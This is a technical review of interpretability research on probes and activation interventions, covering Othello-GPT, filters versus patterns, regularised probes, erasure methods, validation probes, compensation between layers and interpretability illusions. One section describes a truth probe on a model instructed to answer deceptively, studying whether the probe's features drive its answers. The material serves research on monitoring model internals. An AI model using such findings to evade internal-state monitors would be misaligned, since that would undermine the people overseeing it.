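Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict moves in Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs over. The training data contained only lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, with no board and no rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent after. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02 percent when the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

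The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20 percent of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27 to 29 percent on an untrained network. Multilayer probes got as few as 1.7 percent wrong, compared with at least 25 percent on the untrained network. The multilayer probes' own capacity therefore probably doesn't explain their success.

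To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed one square at a time, adjusting the activation in small steps until the probe's output for, say, E6 changed from a white disc to a black one. They repeated this at each of the later layers, which would otherwise restore information about the original board. Then they counted the errors in the network's predictions, treating the moves that were legal on the altered board as correct. Across 1,000 positions, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They tested a further 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network couldn't have memorised the legal moves for them. The average there was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59.

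Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work after all, reaching 99.6 percent accuracy, if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. A disc's colour is therefore an exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, which a linear probe may be unable to decode.

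Nanda's team also simplified the intervention. They added a multiple of the probe's direction for the desired label to the activation at every layer, instead of taking many small steps. The table shows the average number of errors.

| Change to the board | No intervention | Multilayer probe, many steps | Linear probe, one addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a disc over | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

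The network's weights provide separate evidence for the "empty" direction. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which squares the players have used. Nanda and colleagues calculated the vector these heads add for each move and compared it with the probe's "empty" direction for that square. The vector marking a square as played pointed nearly opposite to the "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 means exactly opposite).

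The two studies together also show that a successful intervention doesn't establish what a network represents. Li's team changed the predicted moves as intended using the labels "black" and "white", although the network seems to track "mine" and "yours". On any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes whose disc it is, so the intervention's success fits both descriptions.

The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network often predicted the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Nanda's team suspects that it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Changing the board in 1,000 late positions still worked, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network was still using the board.

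### Why an accurate probe can point away from the signal

Othello-GPT is a favourable case for probing, because the network needs the board state to do its task and its probes were trained on millions of random games. In less favourable cases, even the best possible linear probe can have weights that differ greatly from the direction in which the network stores a property. Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when many of them took large weights in linear decoders, which are probes for brain recordings, to show where in the brain a signal was.

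Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the mistake with two sensors. One records the signal of interest s plus interference d from the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d  
x₂ = d

The best decoder subtracts the second recording from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second recording contains none of the signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat.

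Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a filter. They call the direction in which the recordings change along with the signal a pattern, which here is (1, 0). For a decoder with a single output, a filter w can be converted into its pattern a with the formula

a = Σw / var(ŝ)

where Σ is the table of covariances between the recordings and var(ŝ) is the variance of the decoder's output. Suppose s and d are independent, with variances of 1 and 4. Then Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), and Σw is (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), as it should be.

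The difference matters for interventions. If these two numbers were part of a network's activation, adding the pattern (1, 0) would raise s by 1 and leave d unchanged. Adding the filter (1, −1) would raise s by 2 and lower d by 1. If later layers used d, adding the filter could change the output for reasons unrelated to s.

Regularisation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Haufe's team simulated 64 sensors with a known pattern and trained logistic classifiers on the data. The weights correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty and at 0.76 with a penalty on squared weights. Converting the weights with the formula raised the correlation to at least 0.96 in every case.

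Probes on language models show the same gap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared the weights of each of its 150 probes with the corresponding pattern, and the median cosine similarity was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median similarity of 0.99. That difference was also more stable than the weights. When the researchers refitted each probe on five overlapping parts of the data, the two least similar versions of its weights typically had a similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference.

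### How unregularised probes amplify quiet directions

Haufe's example would hold even with unlimited data. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) describe a further problem that arises when a researcher fits a probe to a limited sample without penalizing its weights. They study regression probes, which predict a number, such as a year of birth, instead of a label.

Their derivation describes each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions, a set of perpendicular axes chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the data. Because they are uncorrelated, the best weight for each direction doesn't depend on the others. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one direction and fⱼ the number to predict, both shifted to have an average of zero. The probe's weight w on that direction minimises

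Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼ fⱼ. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is between the coordinate and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. Its true covariance with the target is zero, but in a sample of n examples chance typically produces a covariance of about σ_v σ_f / √n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target. Without a penalty, the probe divides this by the variance σ_v², so the weight is about

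σ_f / (σ_v √n)

Without a penalty, this weight grows as the activations vary less along the direction. With a penalty, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks toward zero instead.

Suppose there are 8,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. The table compares a relevant direction with an irrelevant one whose standard deviation is 0.01.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with target | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
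|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Irrelevant and quiet | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the irrelevant direction more than twice the weight of the relevant one. That weight, 1.12, changes the probe's predictions by only about 0.01, because a typical coordinate along the irrelevant direction is 0.01. But the weight vector points mostly along the irrelevant direction, so an intervention along the weight vector will mostly change the irrelevant coordinate rather than the relevant one. With the penalty, the relevant direction gets about 2,500 times as much weight as the irrelevant one.

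Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. One was a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, a network has to track how likely each state is, and the probes predicted those probabilities. The other was the language model Llama-2-7B, which completed sentences beginning "[name] was born in 19". The probes predicted the person's birth year from the activation at the end of the name.

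In Llama, the researchers used interchange interventions, which replace one activation's coordinate along the probe's direction with another's. For example, they might put the coordinate from a person born in the 1980s into the activation for a person born in the 1920s. The intervention error is the average squared difference between the decade Llama then predicted and the birth decade of the person whose coordinate was used. In the small transformer, they shifted the activations toward chosen probabilities and compared the output with the correct predictions for those probabilities. As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction from the results of interventions.

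| Network | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Probe, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer | Probe, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
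| Llama-2-7B | Probe, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

On both networks, the probe without a penalty had the lowest prediction error and the highest intervention error. On Llama, its intervention error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The regularised probe and DAS roughly halved the error, so the best directions gave only partial control.

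The variances help explain why the unregularised direction had no effect. An interchange moves an activation only as far as two real inputs differ along the chosen direction. On Llama, the typical difference was about 13 times smaller for the unregularised probe than for the regularised one, so the swap changed very little. The regularised probe mostly ignored Llama's top principal direction, which had a variance of 25,570, so its direction wasn't simply the one with the largest variance.

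The prediction errors in the table make the unregularised probes look better than they are, because the researchers fitted and scored every probe on the same data. The Llama probe had 4,096 weights and only 8,000 examples, so it could easily overfit. In a separate check that held out a fifth of the examples, the unregularised probe's error was 0.05 on the training data and 0.38 on the held-out data, while the regularised probe's was 0.27 and 0.28. An ordinary test set would therefore have revealed the bad probe on Llama.

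Even on held-out sequences, the small transformer's unregularised probe predicted about ten times better than the regularised one, yet its direction had almost no effect on the output. This is the stronger evidence that good prediction on new data doesn't guarantee a useful direction. But the case is extreme. In the main fit, a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held over 91 percent of the probe's squared weight, and variation that small may be little more than rounding error. A researcher who discarded nearly constant directions before fitting would have avoided this problem.

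The comparison also favours the regularised probes in one respect, because Emneby's team chose λ by intervention error, the same kind of evidence they then used to compare the chosen probe with the unregularised one. They fitted each candidate probe only to predict the target. They recommend choosing λ this way because prediction error on the fitted data rose steadily with λ, while intervention error first fell and then rose. Anyone who does this needs fresh interventions to test the chosen probe. The theory covers regression probes, and the team leaves logistic probes, which are more common, to future work.

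The formula also connects this result to Haufe's. As λ grows very large, the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target, and for unpenalised regression those covariances give exactly Haufe's pattern. Increasing the penalty therefore gradually turns the probe from a filter into a pattern. On Llama, the best direction lay between the two. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) moves between filter and pattern in a similar way on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird. It finds that results improve steadily as the direction approaches the pattern.

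### Features a probe reads and features that change the answer

A direction can also affect the output through only some of its parts. *Decodability is Not Causality* examines this for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model that the researchers told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers split the probe's direction into parts using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features.

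They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features twice, once by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most of the features that best matched the probe were not among those with the strongest effect on the answer.

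The team then removed groups of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a sign of general damage. When the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with 12.2 percent of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only ones.

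The features were chosen partly for their effect on the answer, but this sensitivity alone doesn't explain why removing them changed the answer. Removing the 16 features with the highest sensitivity flipped only about 5 percent of answers. Sensitivity measures the effect of a tiny change to a feature, and removing a feature that is barely active changes little, even if its sensitivity is high.

The title overstates the evidence in one respect, because the probe's direction as a whole did affect the model's answers, and removing it flipped 18.1 percent of them. But the team could not find the responsible features by looking only at the probe's weights. When they chose 16 features by how much each contributed to the probe's score, taking into account how active it was, removing them flipped 17.6 percent of answers. That was nearly three times as many as removing the 16 features that best matched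 the weights. Emneby's quiet directions also show this, since a large weight on something that hardly varies contributes little.

Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False", and the model's answers didn't become more accurate. The features therefore influence which answer the model gives, but the experiment doesn't show that they produce the deception. It also covers only one model and one layer.

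### Information that doesn't carry over to another prompt

Removing information and moving it are different tests. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) looked for attention heads that passed three common tests for a role in a calculation, then tried to move the calculation into another prompt. The heads came from three language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, that were doing simple tasks such as adding times or comparing numbers.

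The tests can give different results for the same head, as they did for one of Qwen's. Removing a group of five heads that included it damaged the model's answers about times much more than its other answers. Probes could read task information from the group's activations. After switching off the head, Quirke restored its original activation on the words of the prompt, which repaired 82 percent of the damage. These results alone do not show that the head provides the rest of the model with information about which operation to perform.

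Quirke tested this by copying the head's activation from a prompt that asked the model to add times into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the answer to the addition problem rose by 1.21, but it rose by 1.34 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt. The head had moved something about the context of the prompt, which would have looked like a transfer of addition without this control. None of the heads Quirke tested this way transferred a calculation cleanly, although the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

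Another experiment changed activations along a single direction instead of changing a head's whole activation. In problems of the form (a ± b) × c, the direction separating addition from subtraction was easy to decode from Qwen's activations. Quirke added this direction to the activations while the model was answering, to try to make the model add where the problem said subtract, or the reverse. The model gave the answer for the switched operation in 0 of 32 trials each way. With so few trials, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent.

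These failures don't prove that the models have no transferable representation of the operation. Quirke checked the method with a function vector, a direction computed from examples of a task that can make a model perform that task. Adding the vector raised Qwen's success rate from 27 to 80 percent when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. An intervention at one place in the model may be too weak to override an explicit instruction, or the operation may be spread over parts of the model that Quirke didn't change.

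### Which directions steer a model

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it writes, and probe weights sometimes work well as that direction. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) gives examples in which adding or subtracting a probe's weights changed the targeted detail in a model's description of a street scene and left the rest accurate. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a direction that separates languages in a model's activations and also changes the language the model writes in. Removing the direction didn't erase all information about the language, so the direction is only part of how the model represents the language.

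In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) investigated why some directions work better than others by calculating how much a small step in each direction would change the output of four language models. Most of the sensitivity was in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, out of several thousand. Compared with steps in random directions, steps along probe directions had 38 percent more effect, and steps along the difference between class averages had 90 percent more.

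They then trained probes that could use only the directions the output was most sensitive to. Median steering performance improved by 17 percent on Llama and 118 percent on Gemma, with the other two models in between. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The original probes had therefore gained a little accuracy from directions with almost no influence on the output, which are still worth keeping if the probe is only used for detection.

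The best direction for promoting a concept also varied with context. A direction that worked best in one context kept at most 40 percent of its alignment with the concept in another, and a badly aligned direction could make the concept less likely. Shafran and Geva conclude that a direction's influence depends on both the direction itself and the text the model is processing. A single failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model never uses a direction.

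The difference between class averages isn't always better for steering either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered a Llama model that had received conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The difference between class averages separated the cases best, but steering with it scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of several probes' weights scored 0.530. Neither the accuracy of a direction nor the method that found it was enough to predict whether it would steer the model.

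A network can also act on a direction that a decoding method fails to read. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports function vectors that steered models with over 90 percent accuracy, although the models' output layers translated them into incoherent lists of words. A trained probe might still have read the task from these activations, since an output layer is only one fixed way of reading them. But a researcher who relied on the output layer to choose where to intervene would have missed directions that control the model's behavior.

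## Are interventions more reliable than probes?

An intervention can show that changing a network's activations changes its output, which a probe alone can't. But to conclude that the network uses a particular property, the researcher has to know that the intervention changed that property and little else. Most intervention methods use a probe, or something trained much like one, to find which part of the activation to change, so they share some of the weaknesses of probes as well as having a few of their own.

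### Erasing more than the property

Amnesic probing tests whether a network uses a property by erasing the directions that linear probes find for it and checking whether the network's predictions get worse. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that erasure can make predictions worse even when the network ignores the property, because the probe's direction may include other features.

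As with style and harm, a probe trained to find the widest gap between classes can rely on a confounder even when the property alone is enough for perfect accuracy. Kumar and colleagues proved that the confounder only has to help classify the examples closest to the boundary.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the first number alone. To test whether the classifier uses gender, a researcher trains a gender probe on two women, with activations (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and two men, with activations (−1, −1) and (1, −3). The second number separates women from men perfectly, and the closest examples are 1 unit from the boundary. The sum of both numbers also separates them perfectly, with every example 1.41 units from the boundary. The probe that puts the most distance between its boundary and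 the closest examples therefore gives profession and gender equal weight.

Erasing the probe's direction, (1, 1), from a new activation (1, 3) gives

h′ = (1, 3) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, 1)

The first number has changed sign, so the classifier now predicts the wrong profession. The researcher would see its accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using gender.

Elazar's team used two safeguards, but neither would reliably catch this mistake. Removing random directions as a control would usually do less damage, because few random directions overlap as much with the profession number. Giving the erased property back and retraining the classifier would restore its accuracy, because in the four training examples, adding 1 to the altered first number for a woman or subtracting 1 for a man gives the original profession number.

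Kumar and colleagues tested for this problem with four classifiers that didn't use the property to be erased, because they were trained on data where it never varied. One judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Two classified tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property. The fourth looked for number words in artificial text, with sentence length as the property. Erasure should have made no difference. But when the property and the correct answers were correlated in the probe's training data, repeated erasure reduced the contradiction classifier to guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60 percent accuracy. On the artificial text, accuracy fell to 50 percent even without a correlation.

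Stopping the erasure early could leave the classifier dependent on a property it had not used before. In one run on the artificial text, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted its predictions by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. Kumar and colleagues recommend first testing any erasure method on a classifier known not to use the property. This can expose a bad method, but a method that passes on one dataset may still fail on another with stronger correlations.

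### Erasure with a guarantee

*LEACE* (2023) introduces an erasure method that doesn't require training a series of probes. It relies on a proof that every class has the same average activation if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score for the class's average activation, and for standard losses such as cross-entropy, variation around that average can't reduce the expected loss. So if the averages are equal, using the activation can't lower the probe's loss below that of a constant guess.

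LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations, measured by average squared distance. For two classes, its formula amounts to

h′ = h − [f·(h − μ) / f·a] a

where μ is the overall average, a is the difference between the class averages, and f = Σ⁻¹a, with Σ the table of covariances between the activation's numbers. In Haufe's terms, f is a filter and a is a pattern, so LEACE measures the property with one vector and subtracts along the other. In the profession example, f points along (1, 1) but a points along (0, 1). The activation (1, 3) becomes (1, −1), and the profession number is unharmed.

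LEACE also removes far fewer directions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that one is enough for a property with two values. Twelve parts of speech need at most 11, compared with the 264 that Elazar's team removed. But LEACE can't separate properties that are correlated on average. If the women in the data had a higher average profession number than the men, LEACE would have to change that number too.

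It can also remove too little, because the guarantee covers only linear probes. In the exclusive-or example, the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same average as (0, 1) and (1, 0), so LEACE would leave all four unchanged. A small multilayer probe could still classify them perfectly, and so might the nonlinear layers of a network. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that the guarantee also covers only loss, not ranking. Suppose a linear probe gives one class the scores −1, −1 and 2, and the other class 0, 0 and 0. Both averages are zero, but the second class scores higher in six of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.67.

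### Using probes to check interventions

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure whether an intervention changes too little or too much. They train "validation probes" on separate data and apply them to the altered activations. Completeness measures how close the validation probe's answer for the target property comes to the intended one. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, measures how little the answers for other properties change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two,

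reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

so an intervention that does nothing gets no credit for leaving other properties alone.

Suppose a researcher wants to change a subject from singular to plural. If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the intervention, completeness is 0.9. If the researcher instead wants to erase the information about grammatical number, the target is a probability of 0.5 for each answer. A probe that still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 is 0.4 away from that target, out of a possible 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2.

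Canby's team tested six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. The target property was the grammatical number of the subject, "boy", and the other property was that of the noun just before the verb, "keys". The table shows four of the methods at BERT's final layer, each at its most reliable setting.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
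|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves the activation across the boundaries of linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the answer of a multilayer probe with a small step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Erases the directions of linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection used the same linear probes, so their results must differ because of what each does with the probes' directions. Canby and colleagues reply to critics such as Kumar that the most serious problems mainly affect erasure, and that changing a property to another value works better. With most settings, AlterRep made BERT choose the wrong verb form nearly every time, although BERT normally chose the right one 98.6 percent of the time. But no method was reliable at every layer. Methods based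 on multilayer probes did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep did best only in the last three layers.

Canby's team suggests that the validation probes may partly explain the low completeness of erasure. Every English subject in the training data is singular or plural, so these probes were never trained on activations without grammatical number, and their outputs on erased activations may mean little. The framework makes interventions easier to compare, but its measurements can't be more trustworthy than the probes.

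More flexible interventions face the same trade-off as more flexible probes. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that a more powerful intervention may do more collateral damage, which makes it hard to attribute a change in behavior to the target property. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), a newer method achieved perfect completeness on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and was more reliable than AlterRep and FGSM in nearly every comparison, again as scored by validation probes.

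### When other parts of the network compensate

Suppose an intervention is complete and selective, and the output doesn't change. The network may still have used the information, because later parts can make up for what the researcher removed. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates this with a toy network whose output is

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input, x is the output of an early component and f is a backup. Normally x equals u and f is zero. If x differs from u, f supplies u instead. With an input of 5, the network normally computes 5 + 0 = 5. If a researcher sets x to zero, it computes 0 + 5 = 5. The output is the same, although the early component normally produces all of it.

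Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured a milder form of compensation that operates all the time in real language models (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*). For about 100,000 tokens of text, they recorded the vector each layer adds to a token's running total. In five of seven model families, the vectors from neighboring layers pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Random vectors of the length they studied, 4,096 numbers, would typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened as training continued, so the models had learned it.

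When Patrawala's team changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. Suppose one layer adds 10 units along a direction and the next subtracts 4, leaving 6. If a researcher halves the first contribution to 5, the next layer subtracts only 2, leaving 3. The researcher changed the activation by 5 units, but the result passed to later layers changed by only 3. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering a model often requires unnaturally large changes to its activations. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern, so an intervention may seem weaker in one model than in another for reasons unrelated to the property being studied.

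One remedy is to intervene at several layers. Li's team did this in Othello-GPT, where later layers would otherwise have restored the original board. *LEACE* describes "concept scrubbing", which erases a property at every layer in turn. Each additional erasure can also damage something else, so when scrubbing has a large effect, researchers should carefully check what it removed.

### Patching through an inactive pathway

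Interchange interventions avoid some of the problems of erasure by copying values that the network computed for a real input. But copying only part of an activation can create a combination of values that no real input would produce. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can make a direction look important when the network doesn't normally use it.

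Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers and then computes its output from them:

h = (x, 0, x)  
y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals the input because the third number passes it through. The first number varies with the input but can't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction "disconnected". They call the second number's direction "dormant" because that number could affect the output but is always zero.

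Now take a base input of 1, with h = (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5, with h = (5, 0, 5). The researcher swaps the part of the activation along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one. The source is 4 higher than the base on the first number and equal on the second. The swap spreads this difference over both numbers, adding 2 to each:

h′ = (3, 2, 1)  
y = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is now 5, just as if the researcher had swapped the third number. The information came from the first number and affected the output through the second, although neither number normally contributes to the output.

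To look for this in a real network, Makelov's team gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John gives away some milk, so the right next word is "Mary". The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find directions that encode which name comes first, then swapped the activations along them between sentences with the names in opposite orders. In this example, a successful swap makes "John" more likely than "Mary". The table shows how much each swap reduced the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one, and how often it changed the model's answer. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the average log-odds came to favor the wrong name.

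| Part swapped at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The perceptron's whole hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that activation | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the running total | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping the perceptron's whole activation didn't reduce the model's preference, but swapping one direction within it nearly halved that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when the team removed the part of the direction that can't influence the perceptron's output, as we would expect if the swap had activated a dormant pathway. Many such directions can exist because the perceptron compresses 3,072 numbers to 768, which leaves at least three quarters of the dimensions disconnected from its output. The direction in the running total passed a similar test, and Makelov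 and colleagues accept it as one that the model uses.

The inventors of DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which applies the same test to the third number of the toy network, the answer Makelov's team considers correct. The direction (0, 0, 1) also has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), because changes to the second and third numbers in that proportion cancel out. Without this part, the direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the direction that carries the input to the output.

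Wu and colleagues also deny that the GPT-2 experiment shows an illusion. They consider a swap that changes 4.2 percent of answers a failure to find anything, since the model gets over 90 percent of the sentences right. The preference measure can also mislead, because it can fall by half without changing the answer, as when a swap lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often carry the same signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it can't change the answer alone.

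In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov's team fitted one direction to a single pair of facts. Wu's team replies that such a direction may simply produce the answer it was fitted to produce, and that a fair test would fit the direction on many facts and test it on different ones.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu's team repeated the name experiment, swaps in the running total changed about 70 percent of answers, and swaps in the perceptron changed 4 percent. They disagree about whether an effect through a normally inactive pathway is an illusion or a fact about how the network stores information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating its three numbers can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, but in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix the numbers of separate components. Wu's reply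 shows that the test for disconnected parts isn't enough on its own to settle the question. Swapping the whole component is still a useful check, because if that has no effect, a successful swap of one direction inside it is poor evidence that the network normally uses that direction.

### Any algorithm can fit any network

Wu and colleagues also point out that two different descriptions of how the toy network copies its input both correctly predict the results of interventions. This happens in larger networks too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite work by Méloux and colleagues in which many different algorithms matched the same network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues then prove that any algorithm can fit if there is no limit on how the researcher matches it to the network.

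DAS rotates an activation, swaps some of the rotated numbers with another input's, and rotates the result back. Sutter's team replaced the rotation with an arbitrary reversible function φ:

h′ = φ⁻¹(swapped version of φ(h))

They assume that different inputs always give different activations, which Nikolaou's team proved for decoder-only transformers, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that produces it. They also assume that the network solves the task and has enough activation values at each layer to match the algorithm's variables. Under these conditions, some φ makes the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's after every swap. Because each activation corresponds to only one input, a flexible enough φ can recognise which inputs a swap has combined and translate the result into an activation that gives the required output. φ then performs the computation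 that the researcher attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such functions, using a reversible neural network as φ. They used the task on which Geiger's team had tested DAS, deciding whether two pairs of objects are alike. When φ was a rotation, the match between the tested network and the algorithm got much worse at the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were stored earlier, but with the reversible network as φ, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. Even when the tested network had random weights, it matched the algorithm on over 80 percent of swaps with this φ.

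The result on language models was more extreme. The task was again to complete sentences with the correct one of two names, and the algorithm first determined the order of the names. With the flexible φ, randomly initialised Pythia models matched the algorithm on 100 percent of swaps, although they couldn't do the task. A researcher who saw only this score would conclude that an untrained network had implemented the algorithm perfectly.

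Sutter and colleagues, who include Tiago Pimentel, an earlier advocate of using the strongest possible probe, point out that this is the dispute over probe complexity again. A large probe can learn to multiply two numbers that a network merely stores, and similarly, a large φ can learn to carry out an algorithm that the network doesn't implement. Limiting φ to rotations reduces this risk, but then the method, like a linear probe, can miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues advise deciding case by case. Researchers who have good reason to expect a linear representation can limit φ to rotations, and others will have to weigh accuracy against complexity.

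Testing on new kinds of input partly solves the problem, because the theorem only shows that a suitable φ exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. Sutter's team trained φ on sentences with one set of names. It did well on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different ones, so an ordinary test set wouldn't have exposed this failure. A comparison with random networks would have exposed it, as it does for probes. In the largest model they tested, a rotation's success rose during training along with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible φ was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear representation but say they can't formally justify the inference. Even the rotation sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

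### One direction, four effects

Restricting an intervention to a single direction doesn't settle what the direction means either. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026), who had earlier introduced control tasks with Percy Liang, shows this with two steering experiments on language models. He tests two ideas that often accompany the hypothesis. One is that a vector's length along a concept's direction gives the concept's intensity, and the other is that adding two concepts' vectors combines the concepts.

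In the first experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to find one vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv to the activations steers the model toward task i and none of the others. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Changing the multiple of v changed which task the model was steered toward, so a vector's length doesn't always correspond to the intensity of a single effect. In the second experiment, he found two vectors that steer the model toward two different tasks, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task.

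Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so one could object that they are unlikely to occur naturally. He replies that the usual alternatives aren't clearly more natural. The difference between two classes' average activations and the features of a sparse autoencoder are also odd objects in a space with thousands of dimensions. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He argues that anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition excludes his examples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

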